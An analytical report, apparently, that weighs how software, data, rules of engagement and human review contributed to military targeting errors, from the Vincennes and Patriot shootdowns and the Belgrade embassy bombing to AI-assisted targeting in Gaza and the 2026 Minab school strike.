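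Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Fogarty instead pointed to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", which means unconsciously fitting evidence to an expected story.

The tapes indicate that the radar was not at fault, but they are much weaker evidence about the displays. The large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude in real time, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of rising or falling altitude, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. Fogarty's report mentions Rogers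 more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Crowe later recommended studying such an indicator, in effect admitting that its absence may have mattered.

The inquiry could not settle this, because nobody could extract the display system's recordings. Investigators knew what the radar had measured but not what Rogers and his two senior officers had selected on their consoles.

A change in the airliner's track number may also have misled the crew. Aegis briefly labelled the airliner 4474, then 4131. *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway, in which Aegis made the change automatically and the old number passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have got data for a descending plane. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but that finding concerns the number 4131. The inquiry's own timeline shows an operator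 calling up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the missiles hit, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had really been about 380. The similarity between the two higher speeds may be a coincidence, but it gives Dotterway's account some support. If that account is right, part of the cause was software that reused a number without alerting anyone.

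Senior officers disagreed about whether the crew's mistakes had caused the deaths. In an endorsement attached to Fogarty's report, Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe called Iran's actions the proximate cause and doubted that the false report of a descent had been decisive. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report might have been decisive.

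If Crowe was right, the rules of engagement explain much more of what happened. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, the rules were revised to stress that commanders did not have to wait until someone shot at them. Crowe called this a clarification. The public version of the report omits the text, so outsiders can't judge how far the revision loosened the rules. The captain of Sides, presumably under the same rules, judged the aircraft to be no threat, which suggests that the rules permitted the shot but did not require it. But Sides was about 18 miles away and not in a gunfight, so its captain had an easier decision.

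### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery can work in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They fired in self-defence and hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen.

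The British board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. It ruled out external damage to the Tornado's IFF and concluded that the navigator had not switched it off. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the factors the board thought had contributed to the accident.

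| Factor | What the board found | What a change might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado's IFF | Probably a power failure, with no warning in the cockpit | An encrypted reply would have prevented the attack |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | After a delay, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft |
| Isolated operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | A wider picture would have made recognition more likely |
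| Battery's IFF codes | The crew lacked the codes for one unencrypted mode | Having them would have lowered the risk |
| Classification criteria | They covered missiles from all over the world | Criteria based on Iraq's missiles would have been much tighter |
| Rules of engagement | They let crews fire on a misclassified friendly aircraft | More robust rules could have prevented this |
| Airspace planning | Return routes took no account of where the Patriots were | The aircraft might have taken another route |

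The board also criticised misleading instructions for aircrew flying without IFF. It did not rank the factors, but its wording partly does, since it said only the transponder "would have prevented" the attack outright. This way of reporting shared causation is useful because it shows what each repair might have achieved without inventing percentages. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, so the board found fault with the rules themselves.

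US Central Command's separate investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The two statements don't conflict on the facts, but naming only the transponder places the cause on board the aircraft and leaves out what the battery and its commanders could have done differently.

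The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's use across the whole campaign. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. With about 60 batteries watching, there could have been millions of sightings of friendly aircraft. If there were 2 million and the system mistook one in 100,000 for a missile, it would have reported 20 false missiles, more than twice the number of real ones. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board also found that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It acknowledged that there was often too little data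 to establish the exact causes of the accidents.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that a person could take a second look before the system fired, as Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

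Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks the officer either didn't know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls that reasoning hindsight bias. The officer did have a real check on the system, since he or she could have refused to ready the launchers, but in automatic mode an order to prepare them had the same effect as an order to fire.

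According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command's summary of the F/A-18 shootdown said that the battery had mistaken the jet for a missile and that the command centre had then labelled the jet's path a missile track. In Hawley's account, however, radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. Better classification criteria might fix the error Central Command described, but they would do less about a false track caused by interference.

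*Machine Failing* traces both shootdowns to how the Army bought the system. The manufacturer, Raytheon, didn't test whether operators could handle the software until development was nearly complete and changes were expensive. After the shootdowns, Army researchers began a project on operators' vigilance, widened it to cover 20 years of Patriot's development, and eventually warned against blaming operators too much. Hawley cites, for example, the design of Patriot's automatic mode, which the Army took from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and used in much more crowded skies. These arguments convincingly explain why the errors were likely, but the Army's later choices are also part of the explanation, because it cut training and used less experienced crews after the 1991 Gulf War.

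### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy, killing three people. Its crew believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The case is closer than the others to a modern planned strike because the error began in a target file and went undetected through weeks of review, although no automated weapon malfunctioned.

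The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) explains how the embassy was bombed by mistake. The agency had a street address for the headquarters it meant to strike, but a bomber needs coordinates. None of the three maps it consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated its position with a technique that soldiers use on land to locate distant objects, which is too imprecise for air strikes. The estimate pointed to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

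Several military and intelligence databases still had the embassy at the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away, so a search for protected places near the target found nothing. CIA officials reviewed the nomination at three meetings without discussing how the officer had found the building. Military reviewers then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in the database. The coordinates matched, but the CIA later called this check circular.

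One intelligence officer, who had heard of the nomination by chance, remembered that the headquarters was a block away from the nominated building and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. That evening the officer found supporting information but did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course. Back at work on 7 May, the officer learned that the attack was planned for that night and called again, but the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe said afterwards that they had understood the building to be a legitimate target even if it wasn't the headquarters.

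In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), the deputy defence secretary, reviewed the targeting process stage by stage. He found no fault with the political guidance, because nobody had authority to attack an embassy, or with the bomber crew, who had hit their assigned building. Senior officers normally assumed that a target's location was right, but Hamre thought they would have questioned this one if the target folder had included the analyst's method for finding it.

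The CIA argued that a correct embassy address in the databases would have exposed the mistake, which is probably true, but only because the wrong building was an embassy. If the same technique had been used to target an ordinary office block by mistake, a perfect list of protected places would not have caught the error. The same problem affects Hamre's estimate that the system located 99.9 percent of targets correctly, because a wrongly bombed office might be recorded as a success, whereas a government complains at once when its embassy is hit.

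Both officials were also explaining the actions of their own institutions. According to a 1999 New York Times report, many Chinese officials suspected a deliberate attack. The American account of the errors is detailed and internally consistent, but outsiders had nothing like the Vincennes tapes to check it against.

### What the evidence could settle

| Case | Evidence available | What it ruled out | What the inquiry blamed | What critics said it missed |
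|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Radar tapes, crew testimony | A descending airliner, faulty radar data | Crew stress and expectations, Iran's decision to let the flight take off | Display design, the reused track number, the contractor |
| Tornado | Flight recorder, wreckage, witnesses from both countries | External damage to the IFF, the navigator switching it off | British board: many factors. Central Command: the transponder | Weak testing with operators during development |
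| F/A-18 | Military investigations, published only in summary | A real missile | Misidentification, the officer's failure to abort | Automatic mode, false tracks, poor training |
| Belgrade | Target file, databases, staff accounts | Aircrew error and, on the American account, intent | Location method, databases, review | Chinese officials doubted that it was an accident |

Investigators could separate operator error from system error only where data had been recorded. The Vincennes tapes showed that the radar was right and the spoken reports were wrong, but the display data was missing, so either a careless reading or a confusing screen could have explained the error. Investigators might have blamed the radar without the tapes, but having only the tapes made it easy to blame the crew, who could then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

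Inquiries this thorough are also rare. The victims of these accidents were airline passengers, allied aircrew and diplomatic staff, whom nobody could plausibly count as enemy fighters. By comparison, American assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria almost never included a site visit.

### Checks that share a source

Several checks offer much less protection than their number suggests if they all rely on the same information. Suppose a share *s* of errors is already in a source that every reviewer uses, so that no reviewer can see them. Each reviewer independently misses a share *m* of the other errors. After *n* reviews,

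share of errors missed = s + (1 − s) × mⁿ

If a fifth of errors come from a shared source and no reviewer who relies on it can catch them, and each reviewer independently misses a tenth of the rest, one reviewer misses 28 percent of all errors, two miss 20.8 percent and three miss 20.1 percent, so the third adds almost nothing. Replacing the third with a reviewer who uses a separate source would cut the share missed to 10.4 percent, even if that reviewer caught only half of all errors.

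The Belgrade review fits this model closely, since every formal stage relied on the same coordinates and outdated embassy address. The officer who telephoned Naples had only a memory from a few years earlier, but it was independent of those sources. An outdated record has also featured in explanations of the 2026 strike on the school in Minab.

Human reports can fail in the same way. On Vincennes, three other crew members supported the claim that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached this view independently. The senior air defence officer passed the claim to Rogers without checking the readout on his own console, which would have shown the airliner climbing. Rogers probably mistook one person's error for agreement among several people.

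In the Tornado case, Patriot's software used the lack of an IFF reply as one reason to classify the aircraft as a missile. The battery's IFF query then seemed to confirm the classification, but the query went unanswered because of the same faulty transponder. Checking the aircraft's expected route or calling another unit with a wider radar picture would have added new information.

### How learned software differs

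The British board could judge Patriot's classification criteria too broad because people had written them down. When a program learns to recognise missile launchers from thousands of labelled images, its criteria are spread over millions of numerical settings, and a board would learn very little from reading them. Investigators have to test the program on many images instead. This gives them an error rate under the conditions tested, but no written rule to assess.

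Aegis measured altitude and speed, but the crew made the harder judgement of what kind of aircraft they were looking at. Today's recognition software can classify a target itself. A complete log would then prove that the software had labelled a building a depot, but would not establish whether the building was one. Investigators need evidence from outside the system to determine that, as they did in Belgrade.

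Learned software is in one respect easier to investigate than a crew's decisions. An army that keeps the image and the exact version of the program can run the classification again with a different threshold or an older photograph. Nobody could repeat the events aboard Vincennes with a better display and the same crew still unaware of the outcome. But developers may retrain a model overnight, as they did for Ukraine, and testing the new version will not show how the old one classified the image.

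*Machine Failing* argues that AI weapons will still be software, so efforts to understand their risks should start with older accidents. This is persuasive for displays, training and outdated databases, which can fail in the same way whatever software they are used with. The study's main remedy is to develop software in short cycles with constant feedback from operators. This could have given the Aegis crews their altitude indicator, but frequent updates also make human review harder. Hawley argues that crews must learn from experience when to trust an automated system, and much of that experience will be with an earlier version.

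## Testimony and casualty data from Gaza

Israel's air war in Gaza began after Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Outsiders have no records of it like the Vincennes inquiry's radar tapes or the Tornado inquiry's flight recorder, and no independent investigator is known to have examined the targeting software or its logs. The evidence consists of soldiers' testimony, a few military orders that journalists obtained, official statements and counts of the dead. It is fairly good on the rules of engagement and much weaker on how the software performed.

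### Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Most public knowledge of the software comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war spoke to Abraham anonymously.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. RUSI, a London defence institute, lists its reported inputs as drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and records of how people and groups move. According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. A third program, "Where's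 Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home, which the air force could then bomb.

At its peak, Lavender listed about 37,000 people, most of them junior. The officers said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90 percent of them affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a name. One senior officer, B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking that the voice on the phone was male, because the armed wings have no women. This check could not detect that a fighter had given his phone to a brother or son, and B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way.

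The 10 percent error rate is uncertain. Sampling error is a minor problem, since a sample of 300 would give a margin of about three percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that the rate applies only to the threshold in use when the analysts took the sample. B. said that on days when targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. The error rate on those days was probably higher. It is also unclear what counted as correct. Abraham says the analysts checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians, but elsewhere treats the 10 percent as people outside its military wing.

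Some errors began in the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not regard as militants. A program that learns from civil defence workers' phone habits will tend to pick out other civilians with similar habits.

Six anonymous officers are a small sample, and they don't always agree. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. Another source said that everyone on Lavender's list went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants was ending just as the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's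 report of the same week is not independent confirmation. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham describes some of the sources as whistleblowers and others as people who speak openly because they think everything the army did was justified.

For the New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) drew on a much larger group of more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Sixteen of them described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the military's account than to Abraham's. But three officers confirmed that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough to make someone a target. Other units waited until they heard the person talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. The 20-second check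 therefore seems to have been the practice in some units but not across the whole army.

### The order of 7 October

At 1 p.m. on the first day of the war, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The order covered targets that had never been a priority before, including the lowest-ranking fighters, small ammunition stocks and money changers who worked for Hamas. It also let officers skip "roof knocks," the small warning projectiles that had given residents time to leave.

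Before the war, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said the acceptable ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant, according to a Washington Post article republished by the NZ Herald.

A second order, issued late on 8 October, let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described this as a cap, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota. The leadership dropped the order after two days and did not replace it.

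Abraham's sources gave similar limits of 15 or 20 civilians for junior fighters. B. remembered the number falling to five after the first week and then rising again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander. One source said it authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in the Bureij refugee camp on 17 October. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, based on accounts from 15 intelligence and security officers, adds that the army bombed residential areas when it did not know a commander's exact location underground.

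The change in the rules is the best-established fact in the dispute. The New York Times reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew them, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed.

### Forecasting who was inside

A casualty limit protects people only if the army knows roughly how many of them are in the building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the New York Times that officers routinely relied on a simple statistical model. It divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most the size of a few city blocks, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. The forecast for a building was then

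expected civilians = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents still there

On 16 November 2023, the air force hit a three-storey house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If four-fifths of the neighbourhood had left, the formula would estimate 16 × 0.2, or about three people, in the house. There were 52 inside because dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. An estimate of three would have been within even the limit of five that officers sometimes used before the war, so the old rules would not have saved this family.

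The model assumed that people flee evenly, but families in wartime crowd together. It also needed working phones, but reception had failed across Gaza several hours before the strike. According to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, Israeli military data that Human Rights Watch found online contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

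Even a good forecast could be hours old by the time of the strike. The air force targeted a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had already left, and the bombing killed two women. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved out with his family by the time the bomb fell at 3 a.m., when two other families were still in the building.

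### Israel's replies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) set out their position in a statement updated in October 2026. They describe the Gospel as a tool that suggests objects for analysts to examine, and Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence. According to the statement, being in the database does not make anyone a lawful target. The IDF says a trained analyst must identify each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every strike and forbid approving strikes by category. The IDF argues that both tools make analysis more accurate.

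In an earlier reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, Hamas uses civilians as human shields, and there was no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told the New York Times that the war was unprecedented, that Hamas's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected which precautions were feasible, and that its own methods had consistently followed the law. It also said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

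Much of the military's account is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the military mostly describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. Setting a ceiling of 20 deaths also doesn't mean finding that 20 deaths are proportionate, so the order could coexist on paper with a duty to assess each strike. Abraham's sources said that in practice nobody weighed individual cases when the targets were junior fighters.

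The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. Staff then rank the results and set a threshold. The speaker did not name Lavender, so the program may have been another tool. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) offers a way to reconcile the accounts, in which people define the attributes of a Hamas member, and the machine finds residents who fit and adds their profiles to a layer that analysts can view. A user might reasonably call that system a database even though an engineer might call it a classifier.

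### Assigning the facts to causes

Most of the reported facts fit more than one cause.

| Reported fact | Main cause | Other cause it fits |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 percent of sampled names were wrong | Software | Rules: the army knew the rate and accepted it |
| Civil defence workers in the training data | Data | Software: it learned to pick out similar civilians |
| Lower score threshold on days with few targets | Rules | Software: the same program then listed more civilians |
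| Fighters' phones in relatives' hands | Data | Review: the male check missed men and boys |
| A 20-second check | Review | Rules: officers had approval to skip the rest |
| Up to 20 civilians risked for a junior fighter | Rules | None |
| Attacks on fighters at home | Rules | Software: tracking made homes the easiest place to find them |
| Occupancy estimated from neighbourhood phone use | Data | Rules: commanders allowed strikes on that basis |
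| Hours between the last sighting and the bomb | Data | Review: nobody looked again |
| Unguided bombs for junior fighters | Rules | None in the software: the army was saving guided bombs |
| Few counts of the dead afterwards | Review | Data: forecasting errors went uncorrected |

Rules appear in seven of the eleven rows, though this is partly because commanders can authorise almost any other weakness, including skipped checks.

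### How far the rules explain the deaths

If looser rules caused most of the deaths, bystander deaths should have risen as soon as the order went out, and strikes on correctly identified fighters should have killed many civilians.

Two Israeli attacks on Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, come closest to a controlled comparison. When Israel attacked him at home in August 2014, officers first phoned two neighbours and dropped a warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, the air force struck without warning while he was visiting his siblings, killing him and 20 relatives, one of them two months old. Both attacks had the right target, so misidentification does not explain the difference in deaths. The earlier precautions had a military drawback, since the commander survived.

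Airwars gave the New York Times a count that is consistent with a sudden rise. It recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period since Airwars began work in 2014. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* gives more detail on 551 incidents between 7 and 31 October in which civilians died. In the table, the figures are minimums and the smaller groups are calculated by subtraction.

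| Civilians killed in the incident | Incidents | Civilian deaths | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 356 | 1,210 | 24% |
| 10–19 | 130 | 1,783 | 35% |
| 20 or more | 65 | 2,146 | 42% |

About three-quarters of the deaths came in incidents that killed at least ten civilians, a toll that officers were rarely allowed to risk before the war. If forecasts had been accurate, refusing all those strikes would have spared 3,929 people. The Malaka case suggests that refusals based on the neighbourhood model would have spared fewer.

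The largest group fits poorly with a simple version of the argument, because a limit of 20 should have stopped most strikes that killed more. Some had special approval. Airwars counted at least 92 civilian deaths in Bureij camp on 17 October, well under the 300 deaths that the army had reportedly authorised in order to kill Nofal. Other strikes must have killed more people than forecast. Without the forecasts, nobody outside the military can tell how many of the 65 incidents involved accepted harm and how many resulted from estimation errors.

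+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported in 2025 on a classified database of militants. Most of the militants it listed as dead were junior. By May 2025 it listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when the Gaza health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths, according to Middle East Eye. That is about 45 other deaths for every nine fighters. If one in ten of Lavender's nominations was wrong, as reported, the army would have wrongly targeted one person for every nine fighters. Those people and the bystanders killed in the strikes on them would account for about five of the 45 deaths. Misidentification could explain most of the deaths only if Lavender's error rate were several times higher than reported.

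This is a rough bound. The 53,000 include people killed by ground troops, and the database leaves out fighters the army killed without learning their names, which makes the civilian share look too high. The bound also assumes that the database is right about who was a fighter. The New Arab's *Israeli figures reveal that 83% of casualties in Gaza civilians* (2025) reports that the full database contains 47,653 names. That is about 10,000 more than Lavender's reported peak, and the two lists may use different definitions.

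Airwars found public evidence of a militant's death in only 26 of 606 incidents that harmed civilians. This share probably understates how often strikes hit the right target, because Airwars leaves out strikes that harmed only militants and treats people as civilians unless there is evidence otherwise. Families may also have good reason not to disclose that a dead relative was a fighter, and some targets were tunnels or empty homes. In the 26 incidents, at least 522 civilians died alongside 32 to 60 militants, so the civilian toll was high even when the army probably hit someone it was looking for.

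Newer testimony is consistent with the earlier accounts. *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's term for expected collateral casualties, premiered in Venice in September 2026. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that intelligence officers and soldiers describe mass civilian deaths as a routine part of targeting decisions. In *‘NAZA’*, the directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), call the killing calculated and intentional. Abraham also wrote the Lavender investigation, so the film is not fully independent of it. An interview in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* gives the opposing view, that the military uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage.

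The later tightening of the rules is weaker evidence. From 5 November 2023, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. By late January, they needed it for nearly all deadly strikes on these militants. The air force's use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May. But it was also conserving ammunition, and most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed, so fewer targets could be found at a known address.

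### Software and the number of strikes

Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that the intent to kill on a mass scale came first and that AI supplied the means. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reportedly told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army had attacked 15,000. In an interview that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Abraham similarly said that automation was "very much related to the scope" of the campaign.

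If this argument is right, strikes would have mostly stopped without software once the prewar list of vetted targets ran out. Eleven officers and officials told the New York Times that the air force used up much of that list within days. Building a case against one person by hand was slow, and before the war the army had not routinely tracked junior fighters. An order to attack tens of thousands of them would have had little effect without a fast way to find them.

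The pace of the campaign supports a weaker version of this claim. The army attacked an average of 750 targets a day in the first two days, apparently mostly from the vetted list, and about 410 a day over the next 33. In the 51-day war of 2014, it attacked fewer than 150 a day. Software did not raise the pace above its opening level, but it probably helped keep it far above the 2014 level after the easy targets ran out.

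A comparison with Mosul also suggests that scale mattered. In March 2017, previously the deadliest month in Airwars' records, at least 1,470 civilians died in Iraq in about 85 lethal incidents, an average of 17 per incident, compared with about nine in Gaza. By these figures, Gaza stands out more for the number of lethal incidents than for the number of deaths in each. However, reports from Mosul probably missed many small incidents, which would inflate its average.

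The IDF was already using targeting software before it loosened its rules. It first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021, and the program described in the Unit 8200 lecture went into use in May of that year. When a civilian died in that month's ten-day campaign, an average of eight family members died too, compared with 14 in October 2023. The increase is consistent with the change in the rules, but Airwars also notes that extended families were sheltering together in October 2023.

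The evidence doesn't include a comparable long war fought under the looser rules without the software. Netanyahu reportedly replied to Halevi that he didn't care about targets and that the air force should bring down buildings. If the army had obeyed, it might have killed as many people without a target list. Ben Daniel replies that the officers needed approved targets to give the bombing legal sanction, and that software provided thousands of them. This is plausible for a military with lawyers in its approval process, but it is a judgement about how the officers would have behaved.

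The number of strikes may also have been limited more by the supply of bombs than by the number of names on the list. C., another of Abraham's sources, said that if one attack fell through there were 36,000 more people waiting, and E. said the mass strikes ended because munitions ran short. Beyond a certain point, then, a longer list would not have led to more strikes. It could still have changed which people died, and it made each cancelled strike easy to replace.

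RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools have served speed more than accuracy. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), netzpolitik.org's interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about Lavender, places the cause in the design itself. Its title is a fair description if "the system" includes the threshold and the casualty limit. But commanders could change both without changing the software, and the officers say they did so repeatedly.

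One later figure suggests that a very high civilian share of deaths did not depend on using Lavender to mass-produce junior targets to bomb at home. Abraham's sources said in April 2024 that the army was no longer doing this. About 15 of every 16 Palestinians whom the Israeli military killed between March and September 2025 were still civilians, according to data from the conflict monitor Acled in The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025). The figure can't measure Lavender's effect, because it is not limited to air strikes and Acled counts differently from the ministry.

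### Review as the missing safeguard

The New York Times found that some units required evidence from a suspect's own conversation, while others accepted a database entry. If more human review would have prevented civilian deaths, the units that checked more should have killed fewer civilians. This has not been tested because nobody has published casualties by unit.

Checking identities more carefully could have saved a limited number of people. If a tenth of the nominations were wrong and reviewers had caught them all, they would have prevented about a tenth of the deaths in these strikes. The wrongly listed men's families would have lived, but the families of real junior fighters would still have died because the limit of 20 allowed those strikes.

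Checking who was in the building could have saved many more, perhaps including the Malaka family. Officers sometimes did this by hacking a phone to listen to the people around it, or by spending more than an hour tracing a building's other known residents. Seven officials and soldiers said there was often no time to do this for junior militants. Just Security argues that Israel could watch almost any building in Gaza within minutes, because drones and border cameras covered the territory constantly. It expects the military to argue that nothing better was feasible early in the war and that a statistical estimate was preferable to none. If Just Security is right, the constraint was the number of strikes per day, and a slower campaign would have allowed more checks with the same staff and equipment.

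Reviewers also had little power to use what they learned. Officers had to treat Lavender's listing almost as an order, and five officers told the New York Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of targets a day. These officers were largely following instructions, unlike laboratory subjects who defer to a machine out of automation bias. B. trusted the statistical method more than a grieving soldier's judgement, which suggests that fuller human review in October 2023 would not necessarily have been more careful.

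Reviewing strikes afterward was a safeguard that did not delay attacks, but eleven officers involved in choosing targets said that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it did review a strike. For junior targets, it stopped checking whether the target was dead. American special operations officers began warning in November that the occupancy model was producing catastrophically imprecise estimates, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues that month and the next to use more drone surveillance. According to internal assessments, little or no action followed for at least several weeks. By the time the bomb hit the Malaka house, the military had attacked more than 15,000 targets and had hardly ever compared a forecast with the number of people who died.

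## The Minab school strike of February 2026

American missiles destroyed Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on the country. The evidence here concerns one planned attack, whereas the evidence from Gaza comes mostly from patterns across many strikes. American officials have described several of the steps that led to the Minab attack, but nearly always anonymously, and their explanation has changed as new details came out.

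### The attack and the site

A teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, was in the schoolyard with her preschool class at about 11:16 a.m. when the first missile hit the school steps. A second hit the building less than a minute later. Airwars (2026) found that the attack killed at least 157 people, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Most of the adults were teachers, and several were parents. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a total of 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. Iranian officials' earlier figures of 168 and 175 still appear in a lot of coverage.

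The school was closing because the war had started, but many parents said they were first notified half an hour or less before the attack, and many families had not yet arrived. A strike that evening would still have hit a school, but the building would probably have been empty.

The number of missiles is unsettled, with Airwars counting at least two and a spokesman for Iran's education ministry saying three. Who fired them is in much less doubt. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a syndicated New York Times story, notes that only the United States uses Tomahawk cruise missiles in this war. In March, NPR reported in a story carried by the station Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment had found the US at fault. President Trump nevertheless told reporters months later, "I don't think it was us," according to the Associated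 Press (2026).

The building was originally part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. The New York Times (2026) could not establish exactly when the school opened there. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found an outdoor play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017. By the time of the war, the school had its own website.

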